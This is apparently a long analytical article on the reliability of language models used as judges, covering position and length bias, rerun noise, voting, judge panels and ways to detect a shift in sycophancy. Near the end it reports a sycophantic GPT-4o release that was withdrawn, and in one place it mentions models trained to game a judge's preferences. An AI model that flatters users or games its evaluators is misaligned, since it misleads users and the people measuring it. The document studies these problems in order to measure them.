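| Benchmark | Models | Comparisons, approximately | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
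|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 12 | 30,000 | 4 of 66 (6%) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 10 | 5,000 | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 100,000 | 26 of 351 (7%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 13 | 115,000 | 6 of 78 (8%) |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 10,000 | 11 of 55 (20%) |

On the first four benchmarks, the rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.9. SimpleQA was harder for the judge, which could answer only 4.9% of the questions and was the weakest model on that benchmark. Even so, comparison did much better than having the same judge mark each answer correct or incorrect, which put 38.2% of pairs in the wrong order. However, comparison used nearly twice as many calls to the judge.

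The advantage looks less general in the results for other judges on SimpleQA. Remeli and Hardt report rank correlations, which are converted to percentages below.

| Judge | Its own accuracy on SimpleQA | Wrong order, from comparisons | Wrong order, from direct marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
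| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

Comparison beat direct marking for three of the four weak judges, but Phi-4's comparisons were not much better than guessing. Phi-4 did so badly at marking partly because it labelled "I don't know" as an incorrect answer, which penalised cautious models. Gemma approved 91% of attempted answers, and the few it rejected happened to come mostly from the least accurate models. Direct marking was better for o3, the only judge that knew many of the answers. Comparison therefore seems safer when nobody knows how good the judge is, but it is unnecessary when the judge knows the subject.

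Remeli and Hardt also adjusted the rankings for length, formatting and a preference for OpenAI's models. The adjustments made little difference. This was unexpected because in almost 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to go by something other than the correctness of the final answer.

### Repetition after the final answer

The more accurate model tended to win even when its answer was no more correct than its opponent's. A ranking based only on comparisons in which both answers were correct or both were wrong still put only about 16% of pairs of models in the wrong order, although excluding the other comparisons should have removed most of the information about accuracy.

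One reason was a fault the researchers call echo, in which a model reaches a final answer but keeps going, repeating its last sentence or inventing new questions and answering them. On BIG-Bench Hard, 65% of answers had this fault. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and 98% for the tiny Qwen3 0.6B. Less accurate models echoed more, so penalising echo happened to favour the more accurate ones.

To test whether echo changed verdicts, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs in which neither answer had this fault and added it to one answer at a time by appending the question and answer three more times. They then asked o3 to judge again. The effect was large on pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong. Over the 500 pairs, o3 had originally chosen answer A 65% of the time. It chose A 29% of the time when A had the repetition and 81% when B did.

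On the 108 pairs where only one answer was correct, moving the repetition from B to A lowered A's share by 7 points. The margin of error included both zero and a drop of 21 points, so a moderate effect is still possible. Most likely, o3 relied on correctness when it could and on appearance when correctness didn't distinguish the answers.

### When appearance stops tracking ability

A ranking is more likely to reflect accuracy when the models differ widely in ability. Suppose model A is right on 80% of questions and model B on 70%, independently, and the judge always spots the correct answer if there is only one. A wins 24% of comparisons this way and B wins 14%. In the other 62%, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the verdict depends on appearance. If B wins more than 58% of those on style, it ranks above A despite being less accurate.

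If model A is right on 90% of questions and model B on 50%, A wins 45% of comparisons on correctness and B wins 5%. To come out ahead of A, B would have to win more than 90% of the remaining comparisons on style. A bias large enough to reverse two neighbours in a ranking may therefore leave the order of models that are far apart unchanged.

Remeli and Hardt's models included some very weak ones, and each differed from the next by at least one percentage point in accuracy. When they added 14 closely matched models on GSM8K, agreement with the accuracy ranking fell only slightly. But leading chatbots may be much closer together, and few are likely to ramble on after an answer, so the fault that gives away weak models would be little help in ranking them.

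*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows how a judge can seem accurate by relying on appearance, because the answer that looks better usually is better. The judges compared answers about images and tended to prefer the more informative one, even if the image contradicted it. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, so a judge could get 68% by always choosing it without looking at the image. The judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers made the more informative answer the wrong choice in half of the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

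There is also evidence that judges notice how a model solves a problem, not just superficial features of its answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gave judges only correct solutions to easy problems and used their comparisons to predict how well each model would do on harder ones. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that every new model was as able as the average earlier one. Predictions from simple features such as length had an error of 0.86 and were not reliably better than that assumption.

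The method failed badly in mathematics when the first reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, appeared in early 2025. The judges underestimated every reasoning model, so the prediction error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models of the same period. Hiding the chains of working only roughly halved the error. The link between how a solution looks and how capable the model that wrote it is had changed, and evaluators could not have foreseen this from the older models' results.

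The top of a ranking can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to style. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the few votes whose removal would most change a Bradley–Terry ranking. Removing a tiny share of the human votes could change which model came first. A high correlation for the whole ranking is therefore weak evidence that first place, the position developers advertise, is reliable.

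Remeli and Hardt limit their claim to questions with known answers, and they did not test models trained to exploit the judge's preferences. Tripathi and colleagues tested answers rewritten to sound more assertive, and the rewriting moved weak models well up a ranking. The defenders are probably right when nobody is gaming the judge and the models differ clearly in ability. Their evidence doesn't extend to advice or creative writing, where people don't agree on what counts as correct, or to rankings in which developers know which traits the judge favors.

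### What agreement with people shows

For open-ended answers, evaluators usually resort to checking how often a model judge agrees with human judges. Zheng and colleagues reported the results that made model judges popular. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of pairs when both named a winner, while two human raters agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

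A judge can agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other without being better than people. Suppose that every person sides with the majority with probability a, independently. Two people then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

This equals 81% when a is 0.89. A judge that always sided with the majority would then agree with individual people 89% of the time, because only the person could differ from the majority. GPT-4's 85% is consistent with a judge that usually sides with the majority.

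The agreement rate also depends on which models wrote the answers. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on about 70% of pairs when the models were of similar strength and on nearly 100% when one was much stronger. An evaluator can therefore raise the overall rate just by including more weak models.

People's verdicts may also depend on the judge's. When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. This could be because the explanations covered points the raters had missed, or only because they were persuasive.

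Model judges tend to agree less with specialists. Zarei and colleagues cite work by Szymanski and others (2025), in which model judges agreed with experts about two thirds of the time on tasks that needed expert knowledge. OpenAI's trained judge agreed with experts at a similar rate on GDPval, where the experts also often disagreed with each other.

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* recovered the intended order of quality much better by comparing answers than by scoring them against detailed criteria (rank correlation 0.908 versus 0.150), and comparison took less than half the time. Model judges showed the same pattern. But if length helped the lawyers find the intended order, it could have helped the models too, and part of the agreement between lawyers and models would then come from length.

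Norman and colleagues show that a judge's agreement with human preferences can be a poor guide to how well it identifies the better answer. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappa with the human raters, 0.465 and 0.457. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better, Llama's kappa was 0.283 and GPT-5.4's was 0.606. Across all 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. An evaluator who needs a judge of correctness could choose badly by relying on MT-Bench scores.

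Position bias can go unnoticed in the same way. The table compares two judges that have high repeatability and strong position bias with one that has little bias. A repeatability of 1 would mean the judge always repeated its verdicts.

| Judge | Kappa with human raters on MT-Bench | Repeatability | Position bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.992 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.988 | 12.5 |
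| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 | – | 0.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 did, but its position bias was about 15 times as large. Such bias can be detected only by swapping the order of the answers. By the formula for p1 and p2, and assuming no ties, Qwen 3 8B chose the same position in both orders on at least 38% of pairs.

Judges can also agree on a ranking while disagreeing about the individual comparisons behind it. In the summary experiment, kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, yet all four ranked the summarisers in broadly the same order. This supports using the judges for rankings, but they could still share a bias.

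An evaluator can look for a shared bias by checking whether the judge rewards a feature more than people do. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated scores for language learners' requests, with a length bias built in. The model scores passed the usual reliability and agreement checks. The bias showed up only in the gap between model and human scores, which grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of extra length (about 9.5 words).

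That method treats the human scores as correct, so it can't detect a weakness that people share with the judge. Where the better answer is known, the evaluator can compare the judge's accuracy on pairs where that answer is longer with its accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. A judge with 80% accuracy overall might be right on 95% of the pairs where the better answer is longer and 65% of those where it is shorter. Its verdicts would be much less trustworthy for a model that writes short, good answers. The same comparison works for formatting, confident tone and any other feature that a program can measure.

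## How far a single verdict can be relied on

A judge with no bias towards length, position or its own writing can still give a different verdict when it sees the same two answers again. Language models normally choose each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most probable word, so evaluators often assume that its verdicts will repeat, and most do. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature zero, but as few as 70% at temperature one. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, suggests that the variation remaining at zero has causes such as rounding differences that depend on which other requests the provider is processing at the time.

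### Running the same judge again

Yorke measured this variation by running the same set-up three times on the same day, using Arena-Hard's 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Every run used the same two answers to each prompt, one from GPT-4.1 mini (the candidate) and one from o3-mini (the opponent). GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders with the benchmark's standard instructions, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed.

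The candidate's total score varied by only about a point across three runs (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100), but on average 21.2% of prompts had a different outcome from one run to another.

The total barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in the candidate's favour and 49 in the opponent's. Most were moves into or out of a tie, so each was worth about half a win. The net gain was (56 − 49)/2 = 3.5 wins over 497 prompts, or 0.7 points of win rate. If all 105 changes had favoured the same model, its win rate would have risen by more than ten points. If each change were equally likely to favour either model, the typical imbalance would be about the square root of 105, or roughly 10, so an imbalance of 7 is no more than chance would produce.

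The changes were concentrated on prompts where the judge had little preference. Yorke took the strength of preference from the third run and counted changes between the other two. Outcomes changed on 43% of prompts that the third run scored as a tie, but on about 5% of those with an average label of 1.5 or 2, the strongest preferences. The winner switched from one model to the other on 2.0% of prompts. A clear preference from this judge is therefore far more repeatable than the 21.2% suggests.

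Outcomes should change less often than this in most evaluations, because Yorke deliberately chose two closely matched models. Ayyagari ran four Gemini and Claude judges ten times each at temperature zero, on the original Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The chance that two runs disagreed about a comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. Yorke suggests the difference may be mainly because GPT-4.1 reasoned before giving its verdict, since its outcomes changed much less when it gave only a label. But Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation first, so a more likely reason is that Ayyagari's ten candidates varied widely in ability and fewer of the comparisons were close. Each of Yorke's outcomes also combined two calls to the judge, so it had two chances to change.

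### Separating new instructions from noise

Yorke also varied the judge's instructions across eight set-ups, which combined three choices: whether to use Arena-Hard's criteria or put accuracy first, whether the judge reasoned or gave only a label, and whether the instructions described the prompt as a coding task. Yorke ran each set-up at least twice, for 17 runs in total.

Putting accuracy first gave a different outcome from the standard set-up on 26.9% of prompts. Without a rerun, one might attribute all of those changes to the new criteria. But the standard set-up disagreed with itself on 21.2% of prompts, and the accuracy-first set-up disagreed with itself on 19.3%. Yorke subtracts the average of these two figures:

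excess = 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3)/2 = 6.7 points, after rounding.

| Change to the standard set-up | Change in total score | Outcomes that differed | New set-up's own test–retest disagreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Give only a label | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |
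| Put accuracy first and give only a label | −4.0 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points |

Some algebra shows what the excess measures. Suppose that on one prompt the standard set-up produces a win, tie or loss with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, and the new set-up produces them with probabilities q1, q2 and q3. Two runs of the standard set-up disagree with probability 1 − Σp², and a run of each set-up disagrees with probability 1 − Σpq. Subtracting the average of the two set-ups' own disagreement leaves

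excess = ½ Σ(p − q)².

The excess is zero only if both set-ups give the same three probabilities, so it can be positive even when both favour the same outcome. If the standard set-up gives a win 60% of the time and a tie otherwise, while the new one always gives a win, the excess is ½(0.4² + 0.4²), or 16 points. This kind of difference may explain part of the label-only set-up's large excess, because its verdicts were much more repeatable. It also produced far more ties, 43.5% compared with 18.5%, and switched the winner on only 4.0% of prompts. Yorke can't establish which change to the instructions was responsible, because the label-only version also dropped the request that the judge write its own answer first.

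Only 131 of 496 prompts (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs. A single tie among 16 wins is enough to fail this test, so the verdicts on the other prompts are not necessarily unreliable.

Yorke had no human verdicts to show which outcomes were right, but could check a few answers directly. One prompt asked for a program and included three worked examples. The candidate's program failed all three and the opponent's passed them all. In May, the standard set-up still strongly favoured the candidate's program, while the accuracy-first instructions favoured the opponent's. When Yorke repeated the standard run in August, the verdict switched to the opponent's program, though the provider could have updated the model in between.

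### How often verdicts flip on close pairs

Two or three runs are too few to show how unstable the verdict on any one pair is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each comparison 50 times on 29 tasks, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, and both models' answers averaged over 9 out of 10 when scored separately. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, at the default temperature of one.

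Yagubyan defines a pair's flip rate as the share of trials that did not give the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict)/(number of trials).

The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied greatly between pairs. It averaged 2.9% on 14 tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. The highest rate was 56%, and it could exceed 50% because a tie counts as a third verdict.

A rerun changes the verdict more often than the flip rate suggests, because either of the two runs may give the less common verdict. If a judge picks answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. At the average flip rate of 13.6%, two runs disagree between 14% and 24% of the time, depending on how the flips are spread over the answer pairs. Yagubyan's estimate that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun is therefore too low.

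The average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero. Rewording the instructions while keeping their meaning changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

The study tested only two judges, both small OpenAI models that are old by late-2026 standards, and one of them was judging its own answers. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between trials, so position bias may have caused some of the flips. Ayyagari's results show that the flip rate can differ widely even between judges from one company, so evaluators shouldn't apply the 13.6% figure to a different judge.

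### Winners with almost equal scores

Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer on its own, 50 times. The two answers to a task differed on average by only 0.19 points out of 10 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. Neither judge's scores significantly favoured one model's answers over the other's. Yet when the same judges compared the answers, they usually named a winner, and on many tasks they named the same one almost every time. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can make answers appear to differ in quality when they do not.

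The scores don't quite support that conclusion. The significance test covered all 29 tasks together, so tasks on which GPT-4o's answer was better could cancel out tasks on which it was worse. Small gaps can also reflect real differences. By Yagubyan's estimate, repeated scores for one answer have a standard deviation of about 0.6. The difference between two averages of 50 scores therefore has a standard error of 0.6 × √(2/50) = 0.12, and a gap of 0.36 is three times that.

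Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, provide direct evidence that answers with equal scores can differ in quality. They had judges score answers from 1 to 9 and looked at pairs in which both answers had the same most probable score. In these pairs, the answer with the higher probability-weighted average score was the better one 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama 3.1 8B.

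A repeated preference for one answer can reflect a real difference even when the answers' separate scores are almost equal. But a win doesn't show how large that difference is. An evaluator who needs to know whether the difference matters can also collect scores, or use labels such as "slightly better".

### Why a ranking can survive the flips

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that critics of inconsistent judges count the wrong errors. In the Bradley–Terry model, a text with a lead of 0.1 in strength should win only 52% of the time, so the model predicts frequent reversals, in which the weaker text wins. With a lead of 3, the stronger text should win 95% of the time, and a reversal is good evidence that the judge made a mistake. The log-probabilities of the two outcomes differ by the lead, so a reversal lowers the fit of the model 30 times as much when the lead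 is 3 as when it is 0.1.

That calculation shows how surprising a reversal is, not how much it changes the ranking. For a given set of comparisons, the fitted strengths depend only on how many each text won, and any reversal moves one win from one text to the other. The better argument, which Brocai and Becker also make, is that random errors tend to cancel on close pairs but add up on distant ones. On a close pair, reversals help each text about equally often. On a distant pair, the stronger text should almost always win, so nearly all the errors hurt it. Swapping two neighbours also damages a ranking much less than confusing a good text with a bad one.

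One study tested whether judges that give more consistent verdicts also rank texts more like humans do. It used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. Six small models from OpenAI, Mistral and Google judged pairs in both orders, and consistency was the share of pairs that got the same verdict both times. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, overall consistency had a correlation of 0.56 with how well the judge's ranking matched the human one. The correlation was 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs and 0.90 for consistency on the most distant ones. Only the 0.90 correlation was statistically significant.

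On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. But the two judges' rankings matched the teachers' ranking almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

Twelve data points are too few to show that overall consistency is useless, and a correlation of 0.56 could well be significant in a larger study. The test also changed the order of the texts, so it measured position bias along with random variation. Still, the argument fits the other evidence. Yorke's changes were concentrated near ties, and in Ayyagari's main test, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten runs.

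The defence is weaker for closely matched models. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that such pairs will matter more as judges improve and on leaderboards where the models are close. When Yorke added the three identical runs to Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th. Ayyagari found that, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge on Arena-Hard, the top three changed in more than half of the comparisons between runs.

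Running the judge more times wouldn't settle most of these close rankings. Ayyagari estimated that six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were too small to be reliable with Gemini as judge. A perfectly repeatable judge would still have left six unresolved, because the benchmark has too few prompts to separate the models.

### When a decision rests on one verdict

Brocai and Becker's defence depends on combining many comparisons, so it doesn't protect someone who acts on a single verdict. The verdicts people most need help with are often close.

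Between Yorke's first two runs, 49 outcomes moved towards the opponent although nothing had changed. If a developer had updated the model between those runs and checked whether it had become worse on any prompt, they would have seen 49 apparent setbacks. They could learn how many to expect from noise only by rerunning the old version.

Noise is more dangerous in safety review. Suppose a judge compares each new answer with an approved one, and a person reads the new answer only if the judge finds it less safe. If 50 dangerous answers are hard to recognise and the judge catches each one 80% of the time, about ten of them reach users. Correct verdicts on thousands of harmless answers don't reduce that number. Yorke lists safety review among the uses that noise might harm, but has not tested it. A judge that classifies answers one at a time could be more or less stable than one that compares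 them.

The case is less clear for preference labels, which record which of two answers is better. Developers train models on large numbers of these labels, so random errors can partly cancel. If two answers are equally good and the judge picks each half the time, the model learns nothing consistent from those labels, but they still waste data. A label also looks the same whether the judge prefers an answer 51% of the time or 99% of the time. Yorke also suggests that when both answers are correct, training on the labels may improve a model's presentation instead of its accuracy. Averaging would not remove that harm, because it would come from a consistent preference.

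### Taking a majority vote

The obvious remedy for a noisy verdict is to ask the judge several times and take the most common answer. Suppose there are no ties and the judge gives its usual verdict with probability p each time, independently. With an odd number of votes n, the majority gives the usual verdict with probability

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of n. For p = 0.8 and five votes, the terms for five, four and three votes are 0.328, 0.410 and 0.205, which add up to 94%.

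| Judge gives its usual verdict | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% of the time | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% of the time | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Voting works well only when the judge favors one answer fairly consistently. If the judge gives its usual verdict 60% of the time, it takes about 65 votes for the majority to match that verdict 95% of the time. In the safety example, five votes would reduce the missed answers from ten to about three, and eleven would reduce them to fewer than one on average.

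Estimates based on the average flip rate overstate how much voting helps. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single trial matched the most common verdict of all 50 trials about 86% of the time. Three votes raised this to only 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. Three would have been enough for 95% if the 86% figure had held for every pair. But the easy pairs hardly needed more votes, and some of the hard ones were so evenly split that extra votes helped slowly. The 15 less stable tasks needed 15 votes to reach even 90%.

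It therefore makes sense to collect more votes on borderline pairs. Yagubyan recommends first collecting 5 to 10 votes on every pair, then 20 to 50 on the borderline ones. For many purposes it would be better to stop after the first round and record a six-to-four split as a near tie, because recording it as a win hides how weak the preference is.

Unanimous votes at temperature zero show that a judge's output is repeatable, but the judge may only slightly prefer the answer it picks. That setting always selects the most probable word, so a judge that gives one verdict a probability of 51% will usually repeat it. Votes at a higher temperature better show how strongly the judge prefers an answer, though each vote is noisier.

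### Why more votes don't remove bias

The verdict a judge gives most often may be wrong, and taking a majority vote then makes the error more likely. If a judge favors long answers so strongly that it picks the worse of two answers 80% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts will pick the worse answer 94% of the time.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how often a judge's repeated votes share an error. They sampled each judge several times on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to be difficult, and calculated a correlation that would be 0 if errors were independent and 1 if the judge were always right or always wrong about each pair. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models.

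Voting can do little when correlations are that high. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, which is still worse than guessing. Most of its errors were stable misjudgements, which a majority vote preserves.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a verdict can get some idea of how strongly the judge prefers one answer without collecting repeated votes. Suppose a judge gives the candidate a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The labels would be a win and a loss, which make a tie, but the average probability is 65%, a modest preference for the candidate.

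Wang and colleagues tested whether four judges were more accurate when their most probable judgement was used or when their possible judgements were averaged, weighted by probability. The tests covered both separate scores and direct comparisons, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. For direct comparisons, the benefit depended on the judge. On RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 answer pairs with a known preference, averaging raised accuracy from 68.9% to 74.2% for Llama 3.1 8B when it reasoned first, but only from 88.4% to 88.6% for GPT-4o.

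The 2026 study *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested a model called Jev, which gives the probability that an answer meets a stated criterion. These probabilities can also flag unstable verdicts.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once across five passes over one dataset. All the changes were on items whose average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. An evaluator could therefore have used the probabilities to identify verdicts that might change, and sent them for more votes or to a person. These were verdicts on single answers, so the same check still needs to be done on pairs.

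The probabilities are much less useful after a judge has reasoned. When GPT-4o compared RewardBench answers without reasoning, its judgements had an average standard deviation of 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it reasoned first, this fell to 0.002, because the reasoning it had just written almost entirely determined the verdict. A probability near 1 then shows only that the verdict follows from that reasoning, and another run might reason differently. This explanation fits Yorke's results, in which the set-ups that reasoned first changed 18% to 21% of outcomes on a rerun, compared with 2% to 7% for the label-only ones.

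Removing a judge's reasoning to get better probabilities can lower its accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did slightly better on RewardBench without reasoning, but the smaller judges mostly did worse at direct comparison. If a judge needs to reason, estimating its certainty requires votes from several runs.

### Panels of different judges

Different models might make different mistakes, so a panel could correct some of the bias that repeated votes from one judge leave in place. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven model families. The measure was how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

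effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, r was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 2.0 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.44, or 2.3.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 92.7% of the pairs. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached 99.5%. The best single judge reached 95.5%, so adding the other eight lowered accuracy. Picking the best judge after seeing the results slightly favours it in this comparison, but an evaluator with some labelled pairs could make much the same choice in advance.

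Even agreement among all nine judges didn't guarantee a correct verdict. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the judges were unanimous on 319. They disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 9.1% of those 319. On some of these, the human majority may have been wrong or the annotators nearly evenly divided, so the judges' true error rate could be lower.

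Giving better judges more weight seems a natural improvement. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do this without human labels by adding one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that judge k prefers item i to item j becomes

P = 1/(1 + exp((θj − θi)/ck)).

A small ck means that the judge's probabilities change sharply with differences in strength. If one item's strength is 1 higher than another's, a judge with ck = 0.5 should prefer it with probability 88%, and a judge with ck = 2 with probability 62%. The program finds the strengths θ and the values of ck that best fit all the judges' probabilities. If a judge's preferences are often circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), no ranking fits them well, so the judge gets a large ck and has less influence.

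Qian and colleagues tested eight small open models on summaries of 100 news articles. The correlation with human rankings was 0.494 when all judges counted equally and 0.505 when they were weighted. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504, so the weighted panel did barely better than its best member, as in Kohli's experiment. However, using the panel didn't require knowing beforehand which judge was best. The method needs the judges' probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

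The method gives more weight to consistent judges, so it could also give a large weight to a judge that always prefers the longer summary. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the judges share such a bias, it will remain in the combined ranking. Kohli let some weighting methods use the correct answers to set the weights, but the stable methods still closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

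Most evaluators would gain more from a few hundred pairs with trusted human verdicts than from a larger panel of judge models. They could use those pairs to find out which judge is best and which errors the judges share. Without such pairs, a small panel of different models is a reasonable precaution against choosing a bad judge, and the best pairs to send to a person are those on which the models disagree.

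## Comparing answers for subtle behavioural traits

Evaluators sometimes need to know how a model treats its users, as well as how good its answers are. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. To catch such a change before release, a developer could give the old and new versions the same prompts and have a judge decide which answer is more sycophantic. In principle the same test works for warmth or evasiveness. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) compares answers this way because picking the friendlier of two seems easier than scoring each one.

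Traits are still harder to compare than overall quality. Two capable models usually answer an ordinary question with about the same warmth, so most pairs are close. Judges may also understand the trait differently. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) notes that one person may call an answer "kind" when another would call it "fawning". An answer that solves the user's problem can also seem warmer simply because it is better.

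Sycophancy is also hard to judge because it can depend on facts outside the conversation. Suppose someone writes, "My pothos has yellow leaves because I don't feed it enough, right?" and a model replies, "Yes, that's it. Give it some plant food." This may be good advice if the plant has had no food for years, but if its soil is always wet, the model has agreed with a mistake. A judge who sees only the conversation can't tell whether the reply is sycophantic.

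### How many comparisons a small shift needs

Suppose an update makes a model's answers more sycophantic by 0.2 standard deviations, where the standard deviation describes how much the perceived sycophancy of an answer fluctuates. By Thurstone's formula, the new model's answer should seem more sycophantic with probability

P = Φ(0.2/√2) = Φ(0.141) = 0.556.

A single verdict is therefore nearly a coin toss. The formula used earlier for fixed opponents gives the number of comparisons needed to detect the shift, with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success:

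n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.556 × 0.444))/0.0562]² ≈ 490.

| Shift in the trait, in standard deviations | Stronger answer wins | Comparisons needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 1,940 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 490 |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 79 |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 21 |

The evaluator could instead have the judge label each answer separately as sycophantic or not. If half of the old model's answers get the label, detecting a shift of 0.2 takes about 490 answers from each model, so labelling is as efficient as comparing. If 90% get it, the same shift raises the rate only to 93%, and detecting that takes about 1,000 answers from each model, so comparing is more efficient when nearly every answer shows the behaviour.

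More comparisons don't help when the verdicts reflect something other than the trait. Suppose a judge's impression of warmth is an answer's actual warmth plus half of its overall quality. If the new model is 0.2 warmer than the old one but 0.4 lower in overall quality, the two effects cancel. The new model wins 50% of comparisons, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that warmth has not changed.

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that answers differ little in warmth. Two judge models rated GPT-5.2's replies in 1,080 English conversations on five personality traits. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. Yet their average agreeableness ratings under each set of instructions typically differed by only about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The correlation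 for agreeableness was probably lower because GPT-5.2 was agreeable almost everywhere, so the judges had little variation to detect. In one analysis, telling it to be highly agreeable accounted for only about 5% of the variation in its agreeableness, while telling it to be neurotic accounted for 93% of the variation in neuroticism. The study had no human ratings, so agreeableness could also be harder for judges to recognise.

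### Recording whether the user is right

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, deal with the dependence on facts by defining sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. A model is sycophantic if it validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Their grader, a language model, first labels how well each of the user's claims is supported.

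| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | true in part, but missing something important | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | refuted by evidence | The Great Wall is visible from space |
| Unsupported | could be tested, but lacks solid evidence | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | evidence and experts on both sides | Remote work is more productive |
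| Religious or value-based | evidence is the wrong test | – |
| Unverifiable | about the user's own experience | My boss yelled at me today |

The grader then places the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), with intermediate steps such as clarifying questions and omission. Fixed rules combine this rating with the label for the claim's validity. Explicit validation is acceptable for a valid claim but counts as inappropriate agreement for an invalid one. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a separate fault, inappropriate pushback.

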